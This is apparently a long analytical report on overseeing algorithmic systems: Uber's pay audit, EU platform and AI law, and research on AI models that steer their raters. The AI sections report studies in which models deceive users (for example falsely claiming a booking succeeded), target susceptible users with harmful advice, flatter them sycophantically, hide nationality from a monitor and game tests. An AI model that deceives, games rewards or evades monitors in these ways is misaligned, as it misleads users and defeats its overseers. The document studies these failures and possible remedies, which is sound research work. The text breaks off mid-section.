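Drivers helped choose what to measure. Fifteen of them met a researcher and an organiser to discuss early charts, one of which showed hourly pay calculated in two ways. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job until the passenger gets out. An employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting for a job, and the UK Supreme Court upheld its view in 2021. People at the meeting came to call the tribunal's version "the real line". Drivers also wanted to know about Uber's cut, their waiting time, and whether refusing offers affected their pay.

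Uber's cut was the hardest of these to calculate. The files listed passengers' fares and drivers' payments in separate tables, with no trip number to connect them, so the researchers matched them by time. They could not do this for trips between February 2022 and February 2023, because the column that had contained passengers' fares no longer seemed to show them.

### What happened to pay

The table compares the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in February 2023. The pay figures cover one year on each side and allow for inflation, but not for drivers' costs such as fuel.

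| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, tribunal's definition of working time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Fare minus driver's pay, per hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Hourly pay fell by 3 percent on Uber's definition and by 14 percent on the tribunal's, which also counts time spent waiting for a job. Dividing one pay figure by the other suggests that drivers were busy for about 60 percent of their logged-in time before the change and 53 percent after it. In most months since 2023, they spent longer waiting for a job than carrying passengers. An auditor who accepted Uber's definition would have missed most of the fall in pay.

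One driver at the meeting had said that Uber was "actually charging more than 25%". Uber did take more than 25 percent on many trips, but its mean cut stayed at 25 percent, as it had insisted when press reports put the figure as high as 47 percent. It kept more than half of some fares and lost money on others.

Uber also tended to take a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. Reuben Binns says in the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". Under the old fixed commission, drivers earned more when passengers paid more, so they had little reason to object to high fares.

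The last row of the table is less reliable. It compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024, and Binns and colleagues do not say that they adjusted the figures for inflation. UK prices rose steeply between those periods, which may explain much of the 38 percent increase.

The finding on predictability is weaker still. The researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023, far worse than always guessing the average. The researchers conclude that drivers' knowledge from before the change may no longer help them.

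Some of their other scores do not fit this conclusion. A model trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, almost as well as one trained on trips from 2023. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless, the 2019 model should have failed too. Uber's files changed in 2022, as the missing fares show, and changes of this kind may have contributed more to the worst scores than pricing did.

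### Who volunteered

The sample was small relative to the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and everyone in it had chosen to sign up with a campaigning organisation. It was also fairly young, with 58 percent under 40, compared with 32 percent of private-hire drivers in London.

The audit used only data that Uber sent from October 2023 onwards, by which time drivers knew how dynamic pricing had affected them. Those whose pay had fallen had more reason to volunteer, so the audit may exaggerate the fall. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The take rates are less open to this bias because drivers could not see them when they signed up.

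The audit also cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Drivers at the meeting blamed an influx of new drivers, which would have increased waiting under any pricing system. Binns and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but the University of Oxford's press release says that dynamic pricing "has led to" lower earnings.

Drivers have long suspected that refusing offers leads to less work, and the audit found some evidence for this. Drivers whose hourly pay held up had accepted a somewhat larger share of their offers, though there could be other reasons for the difference.

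The researchers openly wanted their work to serve drivers' campaigns, which may have influenced what they measured. They published their code and data, so a sceptic can try other measures.

Two American projects also pool workers' records. Researchers and non-profit workers' groups developed the Shipt Calculator, which lets people who work for the delivery company Shipt track their pay and share the combined figures. As in the Uber audit, the data showed that a new pay algorithm affected some workers quite differently from others. FairFare collects data from ride-hailing drivers to estimate the share of fares that Uber keeps in the US. According to Binns and colleagues, FairFare influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. The Oxford audit has had less effect on law so far, although Worker Info Exchange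 has used it to press British cities for better public data.

### Green's case against relying on a human reviewer

Governments have mostly chosen to have an official approve what the algorithm recommends, which is cheaper than an outside audit. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two disputed risk-assessment tools in the US. Washington State, for example, allows public agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them.

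Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies require. When the documents cited any evidence on how people work with algorithms, it was usually to express doubts, for instance that people rely too heavily on an algorithm's advice.

The second flaw follows from the first. If the reviewer cannot catch the errors, the review makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without making it any safer. It also lets the agency and the software's vendor blame the reviewer. Australia's Robodebt scheme fits this description well.

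Green does not want governments to give up on oversight or ban algorithms. The proposal is to move the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages:

1. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions must justify this in writing. If it plans to rely on human reviewers, it must produce evidence that they can do the job and that the algorithm improves their decisions.
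2. The agency must publish the justification, and cannot use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and the proposal has received democratic approval.

Polish job centres would have found the first stage difficult, because they would have had to show in advance that their advisers could tell when the algorithm had put someone in the wrong group.

Institutional oversight still relies on people, and those who review an agency's proposal may be as deferential as a caseworker. But they have more time, they can ask for evidence about the whole system, and they can reject it before anybody's benefits depend on it. Applying the idea to companies is harder. A government agency answers to the public, whereas Uber can change its pricing without anybody's approval, so lawmakers would have to create an approval stage.

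Green's argument is also about officials who are advised on other people's cases, whereas drivers have their own money at stake. It is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on a platform's appeals staff than against listening to its drivers.

Some newer evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. In *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight*, Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr (2025) used a controlled experiment to compare management by a person, by an algorithm, and by an algorithm under human oversight. They report preliminary findings that adding oversight can improve decisions and increase workers' trust.

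The improvement in decisions counts against Green, though the experiment's participants had no backlog of cases and no boss who disliked overrides. The effect on trust could count for or against Green. If workers trust a system more because a person supervises it, they may stop checking for themselves, even if that person approves everything.

### Did anybody at Uber review the decisions?

When UK drivers sued Uber over automated firing, a Dutch court accepted in 2021 that the company's staff had been involved in the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely disagreed, finding that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers could not have discovered this from their phones, because an automated message looks the same as one a person has approved.

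The Dutch data protection regulator went further in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations in Europe. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says there was a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low ratings.

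Uber denies this and has said it will appeal. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. Courts often reduce or overturn such fines, so Uber's objection to the size of this one may well succeed. But even if few drivers were affected, that would not show that anyone had reviewed their cases.

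### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, tries to make human review more than symbolic. Article 10 covers the people who oversee a platform's automated systems. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says platforms should employ enough of them and that they should have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the right to override automated decisions. Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), from the network of European equality bodies, adds that these overseers have special protection from adverse treatment.

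Under the same article, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. Platforms must also assess the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part (MindLounge, *Is the algorithm your boss?*, 2026).

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation and a review. The platform must reply in writing to a review request within two weeks. If a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. A driver whose dispute now gets a stock reply would gain a good deal, provided the disputed payment counts as an infringement.

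These rules address several of the weaknesses described so far. Authority to override gives overseers power, training helps them understand the facts, and protection from reprisals makes them less afraid to use either. Adequate staffing might have helped the Polish advisers. The rules do less about intentions, since a platform could still reward its reviewers for closing cases quickly. The overseers also remain the platform's own employees, so the rules improve oversight inside the company but don't provide the outside check that Green has in mind.

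The directive does give outsiders some help. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) note in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and provide a private channel for workers to talk to each other. Such a channel would make it easier to pool records. The directive also has an article on access to evidence, which matters when the company holds most of it.

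Most platform workers do not have these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that only four of the 27 did so. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (in Hungarian), lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three, leaving out Lithuania. They add that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

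Governments that are late can face fines. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting another directive, which protects whistle-blowers.

The EU's AI Act overlaps with these rules but covers ordinary workplaces as well as platforms. It treats AI that allocates tasks to workers, or monitors and evaluates them, as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly about how systems are designed. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely, and should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

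| | Platform Work Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Digital work platforms | Any workplace that uses high-risk AI |
| Authority to override | Yes | Yes |
| Protects overseers from reprisals | Yes | Not in Articles 14 or 26 |
| Date | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Workplace rules apply from 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act's workplace rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but MindLounge reports that the EU postponed them in a package of amendments published that July. An office worker whose employer uses AI to rank staff will therefore wait another year for these rules. The act's reference to automation bias is welcome, but telling overseers about a bias does not necessarily protect them from it.

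### Outsiders who depend on the company

One objection to outside checks is that outsiders usually have to get their data from the company. In the Oxford audit, for example, all the files came from Uber, so they were not strictly an independent record, and a change in one column left the researchers without a year of take rates. Binns and colleagues say that platforms often answered data requests only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers.

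A little evidence from elsewhere can make the company's data much more trustworthy. The researchers asked drivers and customers what customers had paid, and confirmed that the fares in Uber's files were correct. An auditor could do this more systematically by collecting passengers' receipts for a random sample of trips. If the company had falsified 5 percent of the fares, the chance of finding at least one false fare among 60 receipts would be

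1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The company could not know in advance which trips the auditor would pick, so falsifying fares would be risky. But receipts cannot show whether the app offered a better trip to somebody else, so outsiders can check pay more easily than they can check how the app allocates work.

Measuring how well a company's own overseers perform raises a similar problem. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) suggests tracking how many errors overseers detect and how often they override the system. But the reasons for an override can be unclear, as with Amazon's staffing software. And nobody can calculate what share of the errors a reviewer catches without knowing how many there were. An outside auditor could measure that share by adding cases with known errors to the reviewer's queue.

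### Outsiders who act late

The other objection is that outside bodies are slow, and the Uber fine supports it. The deactivations took place between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights group complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the regulator announced the fine six years later. The appeal could take years more. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that earlier Dutch fines against the company are still unresolved. The fine also does not compensate anyone, and a Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

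A driver who cannot pay the rent this month needs a decision within days, so for single cases the directive's two-week limit is more useful than a regulator. Outside bodies are better suited to faults that persist. Researchers published the Oxford audit more than two years after dynamic pricing reached London, but Uber was still using the system, so the findings still applied. The EDPS checklist recommends that organisations keep logs of their decisions, which would at least let an investigator who arrives late reconstruct what happened.

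Large fines can also change how companies behave before anyone complains, if companies expect to pay them. Uber's case is a poor test of this so far, because the company may still pay much less or nothing.

Outside checks also depend on the people the system steers. The Dutch investigation began with French drivers who wanted to know how algorithms had made decisions about their work, and the Oxford audit needed 258 drivers willing to hand over years of records. Outsiders who wait for complaints and volunteers will hear most about faults that drivers notice, such as lost accounts and falling pay, and may never hear about an underpayment of 30 cents a trip. A regulator with the power to demand records could select drivers at random, including those who are happy with the app.

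## The view that AI can be built not to steer its overseers

Auditors and regulators deal with steering after a company has built it in. Uber designed its bonuses and pricing to serve its business, so outsiders can only look for the harm and try to limit it. An AI developer may be able to prevent the steering instead. When a chatbot flatters its raters, this is often because its training rewarded flattery, and the developer decides what the training rewards. If the developer removes that reward, training no longer encourages the chatbot to steer its raters, and it matters much less whether they are trusting, tired or afraid to speak.

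The strongest version of this view is that an AI can be built so that it gains nothing in training by influencing the judgement of the people who check it. It would still change what people think, since any useful answer does. Developers can also test this claim more easily than a platform's critics can, by training the same model with two different rewards and comparing the results.

### How training on approval rewards influence

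Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each rating depends partly on how good the answer is and partly on how it affects the rater, but training uses only the overall rating, which doesn't separate the two.

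Suppose somebody asks an AI whether to buy a used car. An honest answer would include the fact that the service record is missing, while a slanted one would leave this out and sound more confident.

| | Quality | Influence on the rater | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Slanted answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training favours the slanted answer by 0.1, although it is worse. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning it. If the model occasionally produces a slanted answer by chance, training makes such answers more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the general problem and sets out conditions under which people's preferences tilt the reward, which then causes the model's behaviour to drift.

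Now suppose the developer checks a share *p* of the answers against facts that the model did not supply, such as the car's actual records, and subtracts a penalty *c* from every slanted answer it finds. The slanted answer then scores 0.8 − *pc* on average, and the honest answer still scores 0.7. Honesty scores higher when

0.8 − *pc* < 0.7, or *p* > 0.1 ÷ *c*.

With a penalty of 1, the developer has to check more than 10 percent of answers. With a penalty of 0.5, it has to check more than 20 percent, and with a penalty of 0.1 or less, even checking every answer is not enough. A penalty as large as 10 requires checks on only 1 percent of answers, but real checks are sometimes wrong, and a model that occasionally loses 10 points for an honest answer may learn to avoid saying anything definite.

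The 0.1 advantage may also grow. If further training produces a slant that raises approval to 0.9, the developer has to check twice as often.

### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

The best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used models far weaker than today's. People judged a model's work from before and after its RLHF training. In one task, 35 evaluators saw the model's answer to a question about a long story and its argument for that answer, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a general reward model and once with one built for the task.

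| | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the question-answering model invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become lazier.

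These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the experiment and found serious problems in its code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the model. In at least 86 percent of cases, the remaining text lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right.

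Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time with the full story, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the other two set-ups or the study with human evaluators. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text may not explain all of the original result.

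Wen and colleagues' figures therefore cannot be taken as the normal effect of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their results suggest that the incentive matters less when the model can work out the right answer and the judge has the facts needed to recognise it. Access to the facts, one of the four conditions of oversight, may therefore affect what a model learns as well as what an overseer notices. A person who rates an AI agent's long piece of work from a short summary is in much the same position as the reward model that was not given the story.

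### Singling out susceptible users

Unlike paid raters, who usually judge answers to other people's questions, ordinary users rate answers to their own and reveal a good deal about themselves as they ask. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model might use that information. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

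In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs. When users approved of being encouraged to give in, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

When only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users responded well to harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and gave them such advice, while behaving properly with almost everybody else. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, did not detect this.

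A few suspicious users give a large group less protection when a chatbot misbehaves only with the people least likely to object, because the suspicious users never see the fault. A reviewer would have to sample conversations instead. If 2 percent of conversations involve a susceptible user, a random sample of 20 has about a 33 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 100 has about an 87 percent chance, although the reviewer still has to recognise the bad advice.

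Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, some of which they admit were unrealistic. In the therapy experiment, the descriptions of susceptible users included hints that they were gullible, although the chatbot still learned to target them in a version without explicit hints. The experiments show that training can produce this strategy when susceptible users exist, but not how often it does so in practice.

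### The GPT-4o rollback

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings were still of some use, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback.

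OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour looked good before launch, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. The user trial could hardly have revealed the fault, because it measured approval and the fault was that the model won too much of it. The expert testers were better placed to notice the fault, because their job was to judge whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

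OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This supports the view that developers can remove steering quickly. London's Uber drivers, by contrast, have been complaining about dynamic pricing since 2023. But OpenAI removed the behaviour only after it had reached users, and did so by returning to an older model, which does not show how to train on approval without the risk.

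Developers also have commercial reasons to keep using such ratings. Williams and colleagues point out that companies can collect user feedback for free, and that satisfied users spend more time on the product. A developer that profits when people like its chatbot is more like Uber than the hopeful argument assumes.

### Why "do not change the person" is hard to define

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why it is difficult for a developer to write an objective that rules out influence. They represent a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions by a variable, θ, which determines how the person would score each of the AI's actions. The AI influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

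By this definition, a good tutor influences a pupil, and an assistant that correctly warns an overseer about a mistake influences the overseer. Banning all influence would therefore rule out much of what makes AI useful. If only harmful influence is banned, someone has to decide whose judgement of harm counts, and the person being influenced may judge it differently before and after.

In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first and would score the first one −100, but seeing it would convert him, and he would then score each later one +100. Three theories would total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's scores will convert him. If the AI uses only his original preferences, it won't show him any. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI following the same rule would keep him one, even if he later began to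 change his mind.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. These five illustrate the difficulty:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | What they wanted before the AI changed them counts for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds people to views they might have outgrown |
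| The judgement they would have reached without the AI | The AI cannot help them improve on it, and may still influence them badly |
| That of every version of the person | The AI may be allowed to do nothing at all |

They compare ordinary RLHF to judging at the end, because raters give their verdict after the model has had a chance to persuade them. Each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people might not want or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful.

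Making the AI short-sighted does not solve the problem either. It rules out manipulation that takes many steps, but not clickbait, which works immediately. An AI that looked further ahead would at least take into account that users stop trusting a service that keeps disappointing them.

The difficulty is greatest for advice, where the right answer depends on what a person wants. Whether a program works does not depend on the rater's preferences, so a developer that can measure correctness can reward it. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness instead of simulated approval, the models' errors misled people far less often.

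### Leaving influence out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to avoid having to choose the right preferences. The developer marks part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, as "delicate" and calculates the AI's reward as if that part had developed independently of the AI's actions.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The modified objective calculates the reward as if the person were still in the way, so the agent gains nothing by pushing the person and takes the long path.

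With raters, the delicate part would be their judgement. Training would give each answer the approval it would have received from a rater unaffected by its slant. The slanted answer about the car would then score 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the honest answer would score higher without any checks. In principle this removes the whole incentive to sway raters, but somebody has to estimate how an unaffected rater would have judged. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that experiments alone cannot settle this when the effects unfold over several steps.

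The method also does nothing about accidental influence. The researchers tested it on a simulated system that recommended articles to users, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The modified objective slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the recommendations' accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from RLHF and how much from the text that models learn from beforehand, so a chatbot might likewise flatter people without gaining anything by it.

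### Approval before the outcome

An AI agent that works in many steps can also steer its overseer early on to earn a reward later. For example, it might persuade the overseer to accept an easy test and then pass it. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to remove the reward for this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over a whole task, so an early action gets credit for any later reward that it makes possible. MONA scores each action only by

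its immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later.

The overseer gives that estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still make long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. The agent gains nothing by tampering with a later rating, because later ratings do not affect the current action's score.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

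They also trained a model to assess loan applications without using the applicant's nationality, on data they had built so that nationality predicted the right answer. The model had to summarise each application with the nationality removed, then decide from the summary alone. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

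Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy within a single reply, and that the model still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. The slanted answer about the car would still score 0.8. The overseer must also give approval in advance. When the researchers based approval on how a loan decision would turn out, the model went back to using nationality.

Another drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, and did not recommend it for the systems of that time.

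The most recent test used a simple simulated world in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can score twice by blocking a camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the original project's data that the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer used in that version of MONA with one that had learned from examples, as a real one would, the agent still never cheated. However, it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the ideal overseer.

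Heath blames insufficient training, which seems plausible because these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million for the original ones. An agent that rarely completes the task may not be capable enough to cheat, so the result does not yet show that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer.

### Ratings after the outcome

Another remedy is to ask for ratings later, when people know how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping assistant. They trained one version on immediate ratings and another on ratings that reflected a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought really had the resolution they needed. Language models played the customers during training. Then 200 people each used one of the two versions.

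| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once they knew the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Straight after the chat, people were about equally satisfied with both assistants, although one led to much worse decisions. A developer that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

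Delayed ratings remove the reward for false claims that the outcome will expose. They work less well when people never see the outcome. In this study, people who decided not to buy anything learned nothing further, so they could not tell whether the assistant had wrongly discouraged them. Delayed ratings also fail if the AI has changed what the person wants. If a chatbot has talked someone into a harmful habit, that person may still be satisfied with the advice a month later.

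Developers would probably need a lot of delayed ratings. Suppose a share *p* of the ratings for the car advice come after the buyer has discovered the missing record, and those ratings match the answer's true quality. The slanted answer then scores 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.6*p*, which is below 0.7 only if *p* is more than one half. A check with a penalty of 1 had to cover only a tenth of the answers, because the penalty was larger than the unearned approval.

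After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a step toward rating answers by their outcomes. But Farquhar and colleagues warn against using outcomes, because their method, MONA, works only if approval does not depend on them. Liang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by simulating outcomes with a model that is not given the assistant's answer, so the assistant cannot gain by distorting the simulation. For a single piece of advice, later ratings seem better, because the main danger is a misleading answer. For an agent that takes many actions and could tamper with the evidence of its own success, approval given before the outcomes are known seems safer.

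### AI critics and debate

Developers can also use typical methods of scalable oversight, such as giving raters an AI critic that looks for errors or having two models debate in front of them. Both methods are meant to make it harder to mislead by omission. If an answer leaves out the missing service record, a critic may mention it, and an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to. Neither method prevents a rater from being swayed by a confident tone, and debaters gain by persuading the rater whichever side they are on.

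In 2024 Wen and colleagues noted that most research on such methods had not tested them against subtle, misleading errors. A debate also needs a judge who can verify something. Chandna and colleagues report that the judges in an earlier debate experiment did not see the full story but had other information to help them decide which argument was correct.

Even a mediocre critic could in theory be enough. Suppose it reads every answer about the car, and each answer it flags loses 1 point. If it catches a share *d* of the slanted answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest ones, honesty wins when

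0.7 − *f* > 0.8 − *d*, or *d* − *f* > 0.1.

A critic that catches 30 percent of slanted answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones passes this test. But training then favours the slants the critic misses. If the critic ends up catching only 15 percent of slanted answers, training will again favour them over honest ones.

Something like this happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, and in the booking setting it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, a lie users would soon have discovered. The chatbot instead learned to steer users more subtly by talking them out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

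The loan experiment is a less clear example. An AI monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, but the model conveyed it covertly and incurred almost no penalties. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it covertly. The monitor therefore probably did not teach the model to use hints, although it failed to catch them.

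More recent results also suggest caution. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in 72 simulated institutions whose rules contained loopholes. Without being told to look for them, the models rediscovered about 61 percent of the strategies that real institutions had since ruled out. Having models criticise their own behaviour, or write new rules to close the loopholes, often stopped only the shallow exploits. The experiments tested rule exploitation, not persuasion of raters, so they are only indirect evidence on critics.

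### When the assistant steers the overseer

Critics also steer overseers by directing their attention. This often helps, but it could raise the average catch rate while making the most dangerous errors harder to catch. Suppose an overseer working alone catches 40 percent of slanted answers, and a critic catches 60 percent. If the overseer starts reading only what the critic flags, the overall rate rises to 60 percent. But if the critic shares a blind spot with the model it is checking and catches only 10 percent of one kind of slant, the overseer's rate for that kind falls from 40 percent to 10 percent.

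If developers reward the assistant for criticism that overseers find convincing, it has the same incentive to sway people as the original model. They can avoid this by planting errors in otherwise sound work and rewarding the assistant for finding them, because developers then know the correct verdict in advance. An assistant trained this way could still miss errors that nobody thought to plant.

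Overseers may also use a model's written reasoning to help them understand why it gave an answer. When Williams and colleagues let their trained chatbot reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An overseer who relied on that reasoning might have approved the advice.

Developers can measure how much an assistant steers people. They could give overseers a set of cases with known answers, some with the assistant's help and some without, including some that the assistant gets wrong. Comparing overall accuracy with and without help would show whether the assistant improves overseers' judgements. The cases the assistant gets wrong would show how often overseers accept its mistakes when they would have judged correctly on their own.

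## Can people tell when they are being steered, and does a warning help?

Developers cannot yet guarantee that an AI will have nothing to gain by influencing its overseers, so it matters how well people handle that influence. Overseers may fail to notice it, notice it but be unable to resist, or like it and not want to resist. A warning could help them notice, but it will do little for someone who enjoys being flattered. Individual oversight can still work with a persuasive AI if people notice the influence and are willing and able to resist it. Otherwise, it will need outside checks or changes to how developers train the AI.

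### How far AI can move people

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do, and manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits their reasoning. The largest experiments are on persuasion in general. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructing it well increased it by up to 27 percent. These are relative gains, so a conversation that would have moved opinion by 8 points might move it by 12. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A developer who trains a model to persuade may therefore make it less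 truthful without intending to.

In a later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, who were paid to research their topics. All had been at least semi-finalists in major international competitions. The debaters moved people's views on British policies by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a control group who chatted about something non-political. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

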